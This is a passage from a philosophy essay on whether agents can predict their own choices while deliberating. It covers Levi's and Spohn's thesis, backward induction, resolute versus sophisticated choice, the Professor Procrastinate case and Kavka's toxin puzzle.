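Rabinowicz suggests a way to keep the bet from influencing the choice. The friend makes the same offer but adds that, if the man accepts, he will forget the ticket immediately. It will stay valid, and he will learn about it only after Saturday. When he wakes up on Saturday, he will have no more reason to run than if he had refused. His chance of running is 0.2 either way, so he would buy the ticket for up to 20 euros and sell it for 20 or more, and his betting rate equals his credence. He would have to forget the offer too. Otherwise he might wonder on Saturday whether he had accepted it, and run just in case.

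But the diner could use the same device. She could say what she would pay for a ticket on red if she were going to forget about the ticket before ordering. She would then have a betting rate for a present option, and the argument against such rates would fail. Rabinowicz calls the device "a very strong medicine" for this reason.

He then constructs a reply for the defender of the thesis. The diner could forget a ticket between Monday and Saturday, but she has no time to forget it if she decides about the ticket and the wine at the same moment. Forgotten bets are artificial, but measuring beliefs by bets already involves idealisations, such as a bookmaker with no private information. The imagined bet only has to be logically possible, and forgetting the ticket is logically possible only if time passes between the two decisions.

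This reply sets no minimum length for the gap. Few people could forget a purchase within ten minutes, and nobody could within a few milliseconds, but the measurement is imaginary, so the limits of human memory don't matter. The measurement works if the agent forgets the ticket before the choice begins, so two choices a few milliseconds apart are as separate as Monday's and Saturday's.

Choices that take time are harder. Suppose the diner buys a ticket on red as she opens the wine list, forgets it a minute later, and orders two minutes after that, deliberating about the same order throughout. If having time to forget the ticket makes her order a later choice until the moment she settles it, the thesis applies only at that moment and allows predictions during nearly all of her deliberation. A defender could require her to forget the ticket before she *starts* deliberating about the wine. That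 would give the expected answer for both the diner and the runner, but it relies on a prior way of telling one deliberation from the next. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* (1999), which models choices made in sequence, doesn't supply one. The model allows one action per time step, but Spohn notes that it doesn't fix the length of a step, and that a single step could cover a whole course of action.

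Liu and Price say that a gamble on one's own act on another occasion is "quite unproblematic" as a measure of belief. They include past occasions, if the person has forgotten what she did. Rabinowicz's objection suggests that later occasions are more of a problem than they allow, because she would have to forget the gamble before she acts. Rabinowicz himself holds a looser view of how credences relate to bets, on which the man can believe that his chance of running is 0.2 whether or not a bet could measure that belief.

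### Who limits the thesis to present choices

The earliest statement of the limit is Ramsey's footnote on future voluntary actions in *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript that Liu and Price quote. Ramsey says a person can treat such an action as an "intellectual problem" and ask, for instance, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but "only by dissociating one's future self". On Monday, the man would have to think about his Saturday self much as he would think about a neighbour. Ramsey's "only" suggests he saw this as a special stance, in which the man stops treating the later choice as his own to make.

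Levi seems more willing to allow such predictions. In a 1991 essay on choices made in stages, he says that an agent at the first stage may well have probabilities for what he will choose at the second. Rabinowicz quotes the passage from page 80 of the 1997 reprint. Levi's reason is that the second-stage options are not yet available to the agent, who can predict his own choices at other times just as he predicts other people's. The probabilities Levi mentions are conditional on what the agent chooses at the first stage, and the formula does not rule out conditional predictions.

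The limit has consequences for Levi's wider theory. Decision theorists often treat a problem with several stages as equivalent to a single choice among complete strategies, each of which settles what to do at every stage. Levi rejects this equivalence because the agent cannot now choose what she will do at a later stage. He raises this objection against the economist Peter Hammond, who assumed the equivalence when arguing that a rational agent must be able to rank all her options.

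Joyce rejects the crowding-out thesis but makes the same distinction between present and later choices. In a 2007 footnote, which Liu and Price also quote, he says that an agent may ignore evidence about her own acts only if she is currently deliberating about them and thinks they depend solely on her decision. This freedom doesn't cover acts that will result from future deliberations. So on Monday the man can't disregard his record of running on one Saturday in five, though he can on Saturday morning while he is deciding.

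Spohn's position is harder to establish. Rabinowicz says that Spohn seemed in 1978 to consider extending the strong thesis to future actions, and that he "changes his mind" in 1999. Rabinowicz credits Ledwig with pointing this out. But on page 45 of *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn writes that he "granted from the beginning" that a person can have beliefs about her future behaviour when she isn't presently deliberating about it.

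The 1977 paper supports him. In it, Spohn discusses the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes it to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best, for example because the temperature is above 20 degrees or someone has offered him 1,000 marks to do it. He adds that such remarks concern only acts that one doesn't have to decide on yet. His *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978) is less definite. It introduces the principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts, but Spohn leaves for a later chapter the explanation of how this fits with people's frequent forecasts of their own future actions.

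What did change by 1999 was his treatment of later acts that a person is already planning. Suppose that on Monday the man is deciding whether to join a running club, and is also planning whether to run with it on Saturday. Spohn still denies him a direct probability for the run, but now allows him to derive one. To do this, the man considers what "decision situations" he might be in on Saturday, meaning the beliefs and desires he might have by then, and works out which act would be best in each. He then adds up the probabilities of the situations in which running is best:

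P(run | join) = Σ P(situation | join), over the situations in which running is best

If he joins, he might assign probability 0.5 to being rested on a dry morning, 0.2 to being rested on a wet morning, and 0.3 to being tired. If running is best only when he is rested and it is dry, his chance of running is 0.5. This calculation extends Spohn's account of the shorts to acts that are already part of a plan. The man can't assign a probability to joining the club in this way, because he has to decide about it now. Spohn says one could only add "trivially", as a result of the deliberation, that the best option has probability 1 and the others 0. Spohn did change his view, but less than Rabinowicz's remark suggests.

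The method assumes that the man will do whatever is best by his beliefs and desires on Saturday. It can allow for laziness by including situations in which he would rather stay in bed, but it leaves out mornings when he prefers, all things considered, to run and still fails to get up. Such a failure is one of the things he may be worried about if he asks Ramsey's question.

Ledwig (2001) argued for a similar limit in *Some Elaborations on Spohn's Principle*, holding that the principle fails for strategic thinking, where a person plans a series of choices. This fits the reading Ledwig defended in 2005, in which the principle covers only acts a person can perform now.

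### Agonising in advance

The philosopher Frederic Schick disagrees with this limit. In a paper from 2000, which Rabinowicz discusses, he applies the weak thesis to options that a person expects to face. He argues that she can already "agonize" about a future act. If she can deliberate about it now, it is already an option for her, so she can't be certain that she will do it or that she won't.

A woman who must decide by Friday whether to testify against a colleague lies awake over it on Monday. She is weighing the same reasons she will weigh on Friday, so it seems artificial to say that she hasn't begun deliberating. Her case seems typical in light of a comment the philosopher Howard Sobel sent to Rabinowicz, which observed that ordinary deliberation is forward-looking and often about what to do tomorrow rather than at this exact moment.

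If she can make up her mind for good on Monday, testifying on Friday is already an option then, and Levi's thesis covers it. If she can only form a resolution that she may later abandon, her present choice is whether to form it. Suppose she thinks she will testify with probability 0.9 if she forms the resolution and 0.3 if she doesn't. While she is choosing, the formula rules out an overall probability that she will testify, and neither conditional probability gives her any reason to be certain about Friday. Schick's conclusion therefore holds in both cases, even if only the choice she is making on Monday counts as present.

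Levi and Schick still disagree about cases where Monday's thinking will make no difference to Friday's choice. Suppose she expects to reopen the question on Friday and is sure that she will then testify, whatever she concludes tonight. Levi would let her be certain of this, but Schick would not while she is still agonising. Schick is right that people lie awake over such things, but if nothing she concludes tonight will affect what she does on Friday, it is hard to see what she is deciding. Rabinowicz adds that Schick's view would sometimes block backward induction, a method of solving games in which a player may have to predict her own last move before choosing her first.

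## A three-move game in which the first player must predict her last move

Backward induction is a way to solve games in which players move in turn. The solver works out what the last player will do, uses that to work out the move before it, and continues back to the start. When the same person moves first and last, she has to work out her own last move. Rabinowicz gives a short example of this in a note on Schick's view that a future option is already an option now.

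Two players, X and Y, take turns to go up or down:

| Move | Going down | Going up |
|---|---|---|
| X's first move | The game ends with 9 each | Y moves next |
| Y's move | The game ends with 0 each | X moves again |
| X's last move | The game ends with 0 each | The game ends with 10 each |

At her last move X chooses between 0 and 10, so she will go up. Y foresees this, so he also faces a choice between 0 and 10 and goes up. X foresees both moves, compares 9 with 10, and starts by going up.

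### How sure X has to be of herself

X may not be certain of either later move. Suppose she thinks that Y will go up with probability *q*, and that she will go up at the end, if the game gets that far, with probability *p*. If she starts by going up, she gets 10 if both of these things happen and 0 otherwise, so

EU(up) = 10*pq*

and she should start only if this is more than 9. If *p* and *q* are both 0.95, starting is worth 9.025, which is just enough. If they are both 0.94, it is worth 8.836, and she should go down and take the 9.

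To start, X has to be more than 90 per cent sure of her own last move, even if she is certain of Y. Y needs much less confidence in her, because he gets nothing by going down and so does better by going up if there is any chance that she will follow. X can therefore be nearly sure of him, provided she thinks he is rational and hasn't ruled out that she will follow. Most of the risk in starting comes from X herself, who might press the wrong button or lose interest in the game.

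The probability *p* is a conditional prediction, which supposes that X goes up now and that Y follows. Her calculation doesn't use a probability for her first move, because going down is worth 9 and going up is worth 10*pq* however likely she is to do either. She also doesn't need an overall probability of making the last upward move. That would commit her to a probability for going up now, just as the runner's overall probability committed him to one for buying the ticket. Everything she needs is compatible with Levi's version of the thesis.

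Schick extends only the weak thesis to later choices, but even that would mean X could not be certain that she will go up at the end. That would block the usual form of backward induction, which treats each later choice as settled before moving back a step. She could still reason with probabilities, since a *p* of 0.99 makes starting worth 9.9 if she is sure of Y. But small doubts add up in longer games. If X had to make eleven later moves of her own to reach the 10, and was 99 per cent sure of each one given the moves before it, starting would be worth only about 8.95.

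If the strong thesis also covered later choices, and so ruled out *p*, X would know only that starting is worth between 0 and 10*q*. She couldn't tell whether that is more than 9. A cautious player would go down, and both players would get 9 when they could have had 10.

Schick thought that game theory could manage without such self-predictions. Game theorists often assume that every player is rational, that every player knows this, that every player knows that they all know it, and so on. This assumption conflicts with the weak thesis for the same reason as the diner's certainty that she would act rationally. Schick's remedy was to have each player believe only that the *other* players are rational and that they think the same of her. Rabinowicz accepts this for games in which everyone moves once, because a player can work out which move is rational without asking whether she will make it.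 The remedy doesn't help X, who has to predict her own last move. She could be sure that Y expects her to go up at the end and still have no view about whether she will.

### Three plans and two options

X could also think of the game as a single choice between three plans: stop at once, start and go up at the end, or start and go down at the end. Game theorists call the list of plans the *normal form* of the game, and the tree of successive moves its *extensive form*. In the normal form, stopping is worth 9, starting and going up at the end is worth 10*q*, and starting and going down at the end is worth 0. The probability *p* no longer appears, because X now chooses her last move as part of her plan.

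This can change whether X should start. When *p* and *q* are both 0.94, the plan to go up twice is worth 9.4, so X should start, but in the tree, starting is worth 8.836, so she should stop. The two calculations agree if *p* is 1. Otherwise, X has to know whether she can settle her last move now.

On Levi's view, X can't settle her last move at the start of the game. In his 1991 essay *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, he describes an agent who first chooses between A and B. If she chooses A, she will then choose between 1 and 2, and if she chooses B, between 3 and 4. She can make four plans, but at the first stage her only options are A and B. Similarly, X's only options at the start are to go up or to go down. If she gives her last move a probability of 0.94, the plan to go up twice doesn't meet Levi's condition for an option, since she isn't certain that she would carry it out.

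Levi traces his objection to Hammond back to the crowding-out thesis. The connection seems to be that X can assign a probability to her last move in the tree, because it is a later choice. If the whole plan were an option, the last move would be part of her present choice, and she could not assign it a probability while deciding.

Spohn reaches a similar view in *Strategic Rationality*. He calls it naive to choose a whole course of action by its expected value when only the first act has to be chosen now. The agent may know more or want different things by the time the later choices come up. He thinks comparing whole courses of action would be the right method if she had to fix one in advance.

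### Why Hammond ignores the shape of the tree

Hammond's opposing view starts from the idea that acts matter only for their consequences. If two decision trees offer the same possible consequences, a rational person should reach the same ones in both, however her choices are spread over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), quotes Hammond's conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the results of acceptable behaviour.

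This has consequences for how people may rank gambles. Suppose a woman enters a draw that she has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If she wins, she can have 3,000 euros for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 euros. If she loses, she gets nothing. She knows that if she wins she will prefer the certain 3,000. But before the draw, the choice looks different to her:

- If she plans to take the certain money, she has a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 euros.
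- If she plans to gamble, she has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of 4,000 euros.

She thinks the extra 1,000 euros is worth the small drop in probability, so she prefers the plan to gamble. The economist Maurice Allais made such preferences famous in 1953. They violate the *independence axiom*, which says that if someone prefers one prospect to another, she should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Here the third prospect is getting nothing, and mixing it in reverses her preference.

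If she acts on her preferences at each step, she ends up with the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 euros, although before the draw she would have chosen the other prospect from the full set. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it in an imagined problem whose options are whole plans. He calls it "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally follow it at each point. The woman's plan to gamble is choosable but not implementable.

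Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, blames her preferences. He requires that, at every point in every finite tree, a person's behaviour lead to exactly the results she would choose from all those her possible plans could achieve from there. He proves that she can meet this requirement if and only if her preferences rank every pair of prospects without forming a cycle, satisfy the independence axiom, and satisfy a strict form of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under that principle, when two gambles differ only if some event happens, her preference between them should depend only on what they give her if it does. Given some further conditions, including continuity, she must act as if she maximised expected utility.

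It therefore matters a good deal whether a tree can be collapsed into a list of plans. Levi thinks a rational person's values can conflict so deeply that she has no complete ranking of her options, and that her evidence may not support precise probabilities. Hammond's theorem implies that it is irrational to lack either a complete ranking or precise probabilities.

An example of John Broome's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), shows how a missing ranking can lead to a worse outcome. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, and they aren't equally good. Abraham may then rationally set out. At the foot of the mountain he faces much the same conflict, so he may rationally turn back. But turning back there is worse than never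 leaving home, because the trip has already damaged Isaac's trust in him. Abraham would never pick "set out, then turn back" if he were choosing between whole plans.

Hammond thinks this counts against having such values. Levi can answer that at home Abraham could only choose to stay or to set out, so "set out, then turn back" was never one of his options. In deciding, he should consider what he would do at the mountain, and if he expects to turn back, he should stay at home. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because Abraham's values permit either choice at the mountain and so give him little basis for predicting which he will make. He would have to rely on something else, such as what he has done in similar situations.

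In the 2022 paper, Hammond says that a plan "by itself really determines only the first move", and that the agent may revise it when she reaches the next one, so he doesn't assume that people can bind themselves to plans. His requirement applies to the result of her successive choices, whether or not she planned them. Levi's point that a plan is not an option therefore doesn't refute Hammond, who can still say that something is wrong with a person whose own choices lead her to a result she would have rejected at the start. But it does make his standard harder to justify, because his feasible set includes a result that the woman can reach only if she later acts against her preferences, and Levi would ask why she should be judged by it.

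According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Teddy Seidenfeld, another critic of Hammond, replaced Hammond's requirement with a subtler one that people with incomplete rankings can satisfy. People who rank everything but violate the independence axiom still fail it. McClennen defends these people, such as the woman in the draw, by questioning how Hammond's agents choose.

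### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), by the economist Robert Strotz, is an early study of people whose later choices depart from their plans. Strotz recommended choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Philosophers now call this *sophisticated* choice and contrast it with *naive* choice, in which a person starts on whichever plan looks best and assumes she will finish it.

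The usual example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. Their song makes sailors want to stay forever. He would most like to hear it and sail home unrestrained. A naive Ulysses assumes he can do this and sets out, but once he hears the song he stays. A sophisticated Ulysses knows he would stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home.

The *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows both ways of thinking as tables. In the naive table, staying with the Sirens and sailing home are parts of acts that Ulysses can choose between. The sophisticated table has only two acts, to be tied up or to sail free. It lists his later choice as a state of the world, as Savage would list the weather, and gives staying a probability of 1 and sailing home a probability of 0. In Levi's terms, the naive Ulysses treats his later choice as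 an option, while the sophisticated Ulysses predicts it.

The *resolute* chooser, whom McClennen defends, adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even if she later prefers something else. Suppose that before the draw someone offers, for 10 euros, to place the gamble on the woman's behalf if she wins, so that she can't change her mind. If she is naive, she declines because she assumes she will gamble anyway, but if she wins, she takes the certain 3,000. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this and pays, since she thinks a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth the 10 euros. If she is resolute, she declines and, if she wins, places the gamble herself.

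However the draw and the gamble turn out, the resolute woman ends up 10 euros richer than the sophisticated one. This illustrates McClennen's main argument, that sophisticated choosers will sometimes pay others to do what they could have done themselves for free. He returns to it in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a later chapter of his 1990 book. In the next chapter, *Connections*, he describes resolute choice as a solution for people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. A woman who satisfied the independence axiom would rank the gamble and the certain money the same way before and after the draw, so she would have no reason to hire the agent.

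The three ways of choosing differ in how much they treat as up to the agent before the draw:

| Chooser | What she treats as up to her now | How she treats the choice after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The whole path | Assumes that it will follow the plan |
| Sophisticated | Whether to hire the agent | Predicts it from the preferences she will have then |
| Resolute | The whole plan | Settles it now and keeps to it |

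The common objection to resolute choice is that it seems to ask the woman to act against her own preferences. Once she has won, she would rather have the certain 3,000, all things considered, and it is hard to see why gambling would be rational. If she cares about keeping her resolutions, a full description of her options should include this, and she would then *prefer* to gamble. The *Decision Theory* entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may really have in mind later points at which the agent is no longer free to follow her preferences. The woman would then make her only real choice before the draw.

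McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that the objection judges each act separately. According to the *Dynamic Choice* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think an act is rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's concerns. A woman who reconsiders after winning the draw deliberates in a way that costs her 10 euros each time someone makes her this offer. Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, argues more cautiously that there is rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. He also thinks a planner should consider whether she will regret abandoning it. More recently, he has suggested that this pressure may apply to preferences too, so that a rational planner comes to prefer what she planned.

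The argument about the 10 euros shows that the woman would be better off if she were resolute, and a sophisticated chooser can accept that. She pays the agent because she doesn't expect to gamble when the time comes. Whether she may make that prediction depends on whether she can settle the matter in advance, as it did for the woman deciding whether to testify.

X has to answer the same question about herself before she values starting at 10*q*. With *q* at 0.94, a resolute X would start, because she treats her last move as settled. But deciding to be resolute isn't enough to settle it. If she has abandoned about one such plan in seventeen, that record is a reason to keep *p* near 0.94, in which case she should take the 9.

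## Professor Procrastinate, who expects to choose badly

A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. Ideally, he would accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never finish it, and the book would go unreviewed. He would be free to start on any morning, but each morning he would choose to do something else. If he declines, someone less suited will write a passable review.

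Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published this case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith had described a similar case in 1978, in which a student asks a professor for comments on a job talk. The professor is in much the same position as X in the three-move game when she is sure of Y. He can stop now and get a decent result, or take a first step that leads to the best result or the worst, depending on what he does later. If a good review is worth 10, a passable one 6 and none 0, accepting is worth 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that he would write the review if he accepted. He should accept only if *p* is above 0.6, and he thinks it is close to 0. X's decision affected only the two players' winnings, but other people are relying on the professor, so philosophers also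 ask what he *morally* ought to do.

### Whether he ought to accept

*Actualists* think he ought to decline because, on their view, a person ought to do whatever would turn out best, given what she would do afterwards. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over his life. Both sides agree that he could write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about whether the fact that he wouldn't write it affects what he ought to do now.

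The main objection to possibilism is that following it may bring about the worst outcome. If the professor accepts, he won't write the review, yet possibilists would tell him to accept even if the result were a ruined career or a death. Some of them reply that he has two obligations. He ought to accept and write the review, but *given that* he won't write it, he ought to decline. This softens the verdict, but it still leaves him with two conflicting answers to the invitation, and he can't give both.

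A friend who knew the professor well would surely advise him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts this but thinks the advice would be false. He compares the advice to telling a contrary child to turn left when lives depend on the child turning right. The comparison doesn't help much when the professor is advising himself, since he can't influence his own choice by telling himself something he believes is false.

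Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could refrain on both days. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today only because he himself is ready to kill ten tomorrow.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, try to meet this objection by giving two verdicts. They conclude that the professor ought to decline when they compare declining with accepting, but that he ought to accept and write the review when they compare whole courses of action. He can't do both, but he ought to decline only because he would fail to write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline, so he can do everything he ought to do.

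*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post by another actualist, objects that this reply needs a definite fact about what he would do. If he is only very unlikely to write the review, then even if he surprises everyone by writing it, it was still very unlikely that he would, and the reason for declining remains. The post concludes that he simply ought to decline, arguing that reasons can guide a person in performing an act but not a whole sequence of acts. For a similar reason, Levi denied that X's plan for the whole game was one of her options.

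### Which forecasts can count

Another of Smith's cases shows what goes wrong when people treat a present choice as a given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she isn't going to accelerate. Changing lanes would disrupt traffic less if she also accelerated. It seems that she should accelerate, since she is going to change lanes, and that she shouldn't change lanes, since she isn't going to accelerate. But if she follows both pieces of advice, she will speed up in her own lane and hit the truck.

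Jones controls both acts now, so she shouldn't plan either one around a forecast of the other. *Securitists*, who take a position between actualism and possibilism, therefore hold that a forecast affects what a person ought to do only if she can't presently control whether it comes true. If any resolution the professor could make today would get the review written, he can't use the forecast as an excuse. If none would, writing the review is a later choice, and the forecast is relevant to today's choice.

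In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, White makes a similar distinction. A man who sees a child drowning can't escape the duty to help by saying "but I'm not gonna", a reply White takes from David Enoch. The man's present unwillingness doesn't affect what he has most reason to do, but his later unwillingness might. White also explains why a prediction of one's present choice is a poor reason to act on. Suppose a woman in bed thinks she will probably stay there, and takes this as a reason to get up. The more this reason persuades her, the less likely she is to stay in bed, and the reason disappears.

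As White notes, Spohn's and Levi's argument applies only to forecasts like the woman's. The professor's forecast is a conditional prediction about a later choice, so the crowding-out thesis permits it. Possibilists can also accept that it is accurate. Whether he may decline *because* of the forecast is a separate question, about responsibility. White imagines a friend who has just received a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better but insists he is only making a prediction. His prediction may well be right, but he seems to be avoiding a decision that is his to make.

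### Treating weakness as difficulty

Berislav Marušić thinks the evasion begins with the prediction. In his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*, which White discusses, he says people engage in "epistemic evasion" if they use evidence to settle whether they will do something that is up to them when they should be weighing the reasons for doing it. His objection goes well beyond the crowding-out thesis, because it also covers later choices that Levi and Spohn think people can predict.

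Marušić wants the professor to take his record into account. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that a person should treat evidence of likely failure as evidence of how difficult the plan is. In their version of Marušić's marathon case, the runner has an 80 per cent chance of going through with the race if she gets a place. She should ask whether the race is worth so much effort and, if it is, plan for the difficulty. She might join a training group, or watch *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race if she expects to lose heart. But they think it would be incoherent for her to conclude both that she will run and that there is a 20 per cent chance she won't.

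They compare two ways she might miss the race. A sprained ankle would give her a reason not to run, so she can sensibly decide to run unless she is injured. Wanting to sleep in would not, so if she decides to run unless she wants to sleep in, she has only decided to see how she feels.

This is good advice for a professor who hasn't yet tried to manage his habit. He could promise a colleague a draft by a certain date, or set a morning aside each week. If such measures would work, actualists would also tell him to accept. The two views give different advice if he has tried everything and expects to fail again. Hieronymi doubts that "difficulty" is the right word for his problem. Writing the review might be his easiest option if he could count on himself to do it. He expects to fail because he is unreliable, and planning for a hard task doesn't help him decide what to do about that.

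White replies to the charge of evasion that when the professor predicts he won't write the review, he admits that he can't settle the matter today. He doesn't deny that he will be the one who fails to write it, or that he will be to blame. This reply seems right, and it fits Levi's reason for allowing such predictions.

Marušić also worries that people who rely on forecasts will give too little weight to their reasons. If they can't sensibly intend to do something because they expect to fail, they may stop asking how much it matters. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without saying a word. But confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. His forecast lowers the expected value of going in without making his reasons for confessing any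 less important.

### Coping with a fault and profiting from it

White thinks that people may use forecasts of their own bad behaviour for some purposes but not others. Suppose a man would like to call his mother on Mother's Day, but their calls usually end with him saying something cruel, so he emails her instead. Now suppose Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and is almost sure to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will impress the popular crowd.

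Both men choose a second-best course because they expect to fail at the best one. The son's email is better than a cruel call, and a betrayal that gains Pierre something is, in one way, better than one that gains him nothing. A calculation of expected value could support both choices, but White accepts the son's and rejects Pierre's.

Under his test, a person's reason for preferring the second-best course to the worst counts only if it isn't also a reason for preferring the second-best course to the best. The son wants to spare his mother's feelings, and a kind call would have served that aim even better, so his reason counts. Pierre's wish to be popular doesn't count. It favours telling the secret now over telling it pointlessly later, but it also favours telling it now over keeping quiet, and there his duty to his friend overrides it. White calls this limit an "anti-opportunism constraint"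 because it stops people from using their expected failures to get things they would otherwise have to give up.

White thinks Pierre would be wrong even if he told the secret to cheer somebody up, so the problem doesn't depend on selfishness. But Pierre could tell it now if he expected that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would harm his friend much more. His reason for telling it, protecting his friend's reputation, is also a reason to keep quiet, so he isn't exploiting his weakness.

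On this test, the professor may decline so that the book gets reviewed. If the review matters more than his writing something more enjoyable, he may not treat the freedom to do so as a reason to decline. The test therefore explains how he can decline without simply giving in to his habit, which actualism alone doesn't explain.

White isn't sure that one test is enough. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and keeping it would then save her 10 dollars. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so her reason passes the test, even though keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely. White considers a further rule that people should give less weight to the drawbacks of steps that would help them succeed, such as throwing the pack away. He leaves open whether the rule is needed, since the value of quitting may already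 outweigh the 10 dollars.

In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson explain differently what Pierre does wrong. They distinguish ordinary reasons, which a person can weigh against one another, from duties such as keeping a promise, which stop certain reasons from counting at all. Popularity can't justify betraying a friend's trust, whatever Pierre expects to do later, and even if he expects someone else to reveal the secret. Similarly, a person may not steal something small merely to prevent a larger theft by herself or anyone else.

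Before he replies to the journal, the professor may consider his record freely. Once he has accepted, he can't drop the review for a more interesting project just because he is more likely to finish that one. Duties can still give way to serious enough reasons. For example, Schwenkler and Bierson think that a penniless rescuer taking food to a child stranded in the desert may take extra from a bakery without paying if she will probably eat some of the child's food herself. On their account, a person can treat a forecast of her own later choice much as she would treat a forecast of someone else's. This view is simpler than White's and closer to Levi's.

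### A friend who already knows

Hieronymi's handout for a May 2026 talk, *Decision and Prediction*, lists several things that people can do when they expect to choose badly. The professor could change the forecast, for instance by making a side bet that would make failure expensive. He could resolve to prove it wrong, which Hieronymi thinks would be irresponsible when others may suffer if he fails. Or he could decline and take the next-best outcome, which she recommends if he can't find a good strategy. Even then, he is planning around himself as if he were someone else. Ramsey's remark about "dissociating one's future self" describes this well. Hieronymi calls this ordinary weakness of will and attributes the trouble to the mismatch between what he expects to decide and what he wants himself to decide.

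Hieronymi sees nothing wrong with predicting a decision, even with certainty and even while making it, as long as the prediction and the decision match. Her draft of April 2026 gives the example of a woman who is undecided about adopting a child but trusts her best friend's word that she will. Hieronymi uses a friend's word because, as Moran's idea of transparency suggests, a forecast based on the woman's own view of the reasons might just be her decision. The woman says she knows she will adopt, but she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. When she gradually comes to see them that way, she has no cause to give up the forecast and is more likely to think that her friend knows her very well.

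Hieronymi argues that the woman can regard her future as both open and certain. It is open because it depends on her decision, and she can be certain what she will decide. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of causing a fatal illness, whatever the patient does. The patient's future is uncertain, but she can't decide whether she will fall ill. Decisions are pointless when they can't affect the outcome, but a certain outcome may still depend on a decision. Hieronymi also denies that a person must seriously imagine the option she rejects, since people can settle whether twice two is four without imagining that it isn't.

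This challenges the weak thesis as well as the strong one, because the woman is certain about a *present* choice. On Levi's view, if she fully believes that she will adopt, she has nothing left to decide.

A defender of the thesis may do best to ask what she would do if, after a month, the case against adopting looked stronger. If she is prepared to decide against it, she has treated that as a serious possibility all along, and her "I know I will" expressed great confidence but not full belief in Levi's sense. If she would instead keep thinking until she reached the answer her friend predicted, she regards her present conclusion as provisional. She is then certain of a later choice, which Levi allows.

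This answer protects the weak thesis but not the strong one, because great confidence is still a credence in a present option. The defender could adopt the milder reading that Rabinowicz mentions and let the woman keep an observer's forecast. Hieronymi's account makes this fairly easy to accept, since the woman decides by considering reasons for adopting, and her friend's confidence needn't be one of them. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, likewise concludes that people should not always take foreknowledge for granted when deliberating.

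The answer is weakest at the end of the deliberation. By then the woman may see the reasons as her friend said she would, and have no doubt about what she will decide. A defender can say that she has already decided. Hieronymi would disagree, because she thinks a person can believe the reasons favour an act and still fail to act on them, as weak-willed people often do. If so, the woman still has to make her decision even though she no longer doubts what it will be.

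## How long one deliberation lasts: the toxin puzzle and Death in Damascus

On Monday evening a scientist offers a woman 10,000 dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon on Tuesday. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours but do her no lasting harm. A brain scan at midnight will show whether she has the intention. The money depends only on the scan, so she can keep it even if she never drinks the toxin.

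The philosopher Gregory Kavka published this *toxin puzzle* in 1983. By noon the woman will have no reason to drink. Suppose she would pay 500 dollars to avoid being sick. If the scanner found the intention, she ends up with the equivalent of 9,500 dollars if she drinks and 10,000 if she doesn't. If it found none, she loses the equivalent of 500 dollars if she drinks and nothing if she doesn't. She can work this out on Monday, so she expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she can intend to do something she expects not to do.

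Whether drinking is a later choice depends on when she decides, not on the twelve hours between the scan and the drink.

### Deciding at noon and deciding before midnight

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, diagrams the puzzle in two ways. Squares stand for acts, circles for events outside the agent's direct control, and triangles for decisions, with arrows running from causes to effects. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind, including its beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. He complains that most decision theorists use one symbol for both the decision and the act, which hides any gap between them.

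In the noon diagram, the decision triangle comes just before the drinking. One arrow runs from the decision to the drinking, and another from the drinking to the sickness. No arrow runs from the decision to the scan or the reward. A woman in this situation decides when she is standing in front of the glass, and she doesn't drink.

In the midnight diagram, the triangle comes before the scan, with arrows to both the scan and the drinking. The same decision now causes both the money and the sickness. Deciding to drink is worth 9,500 dollars and deciding not to is worth nothing, so she decides to drink. At noon she drinks the toxin "without wasting any further thought".

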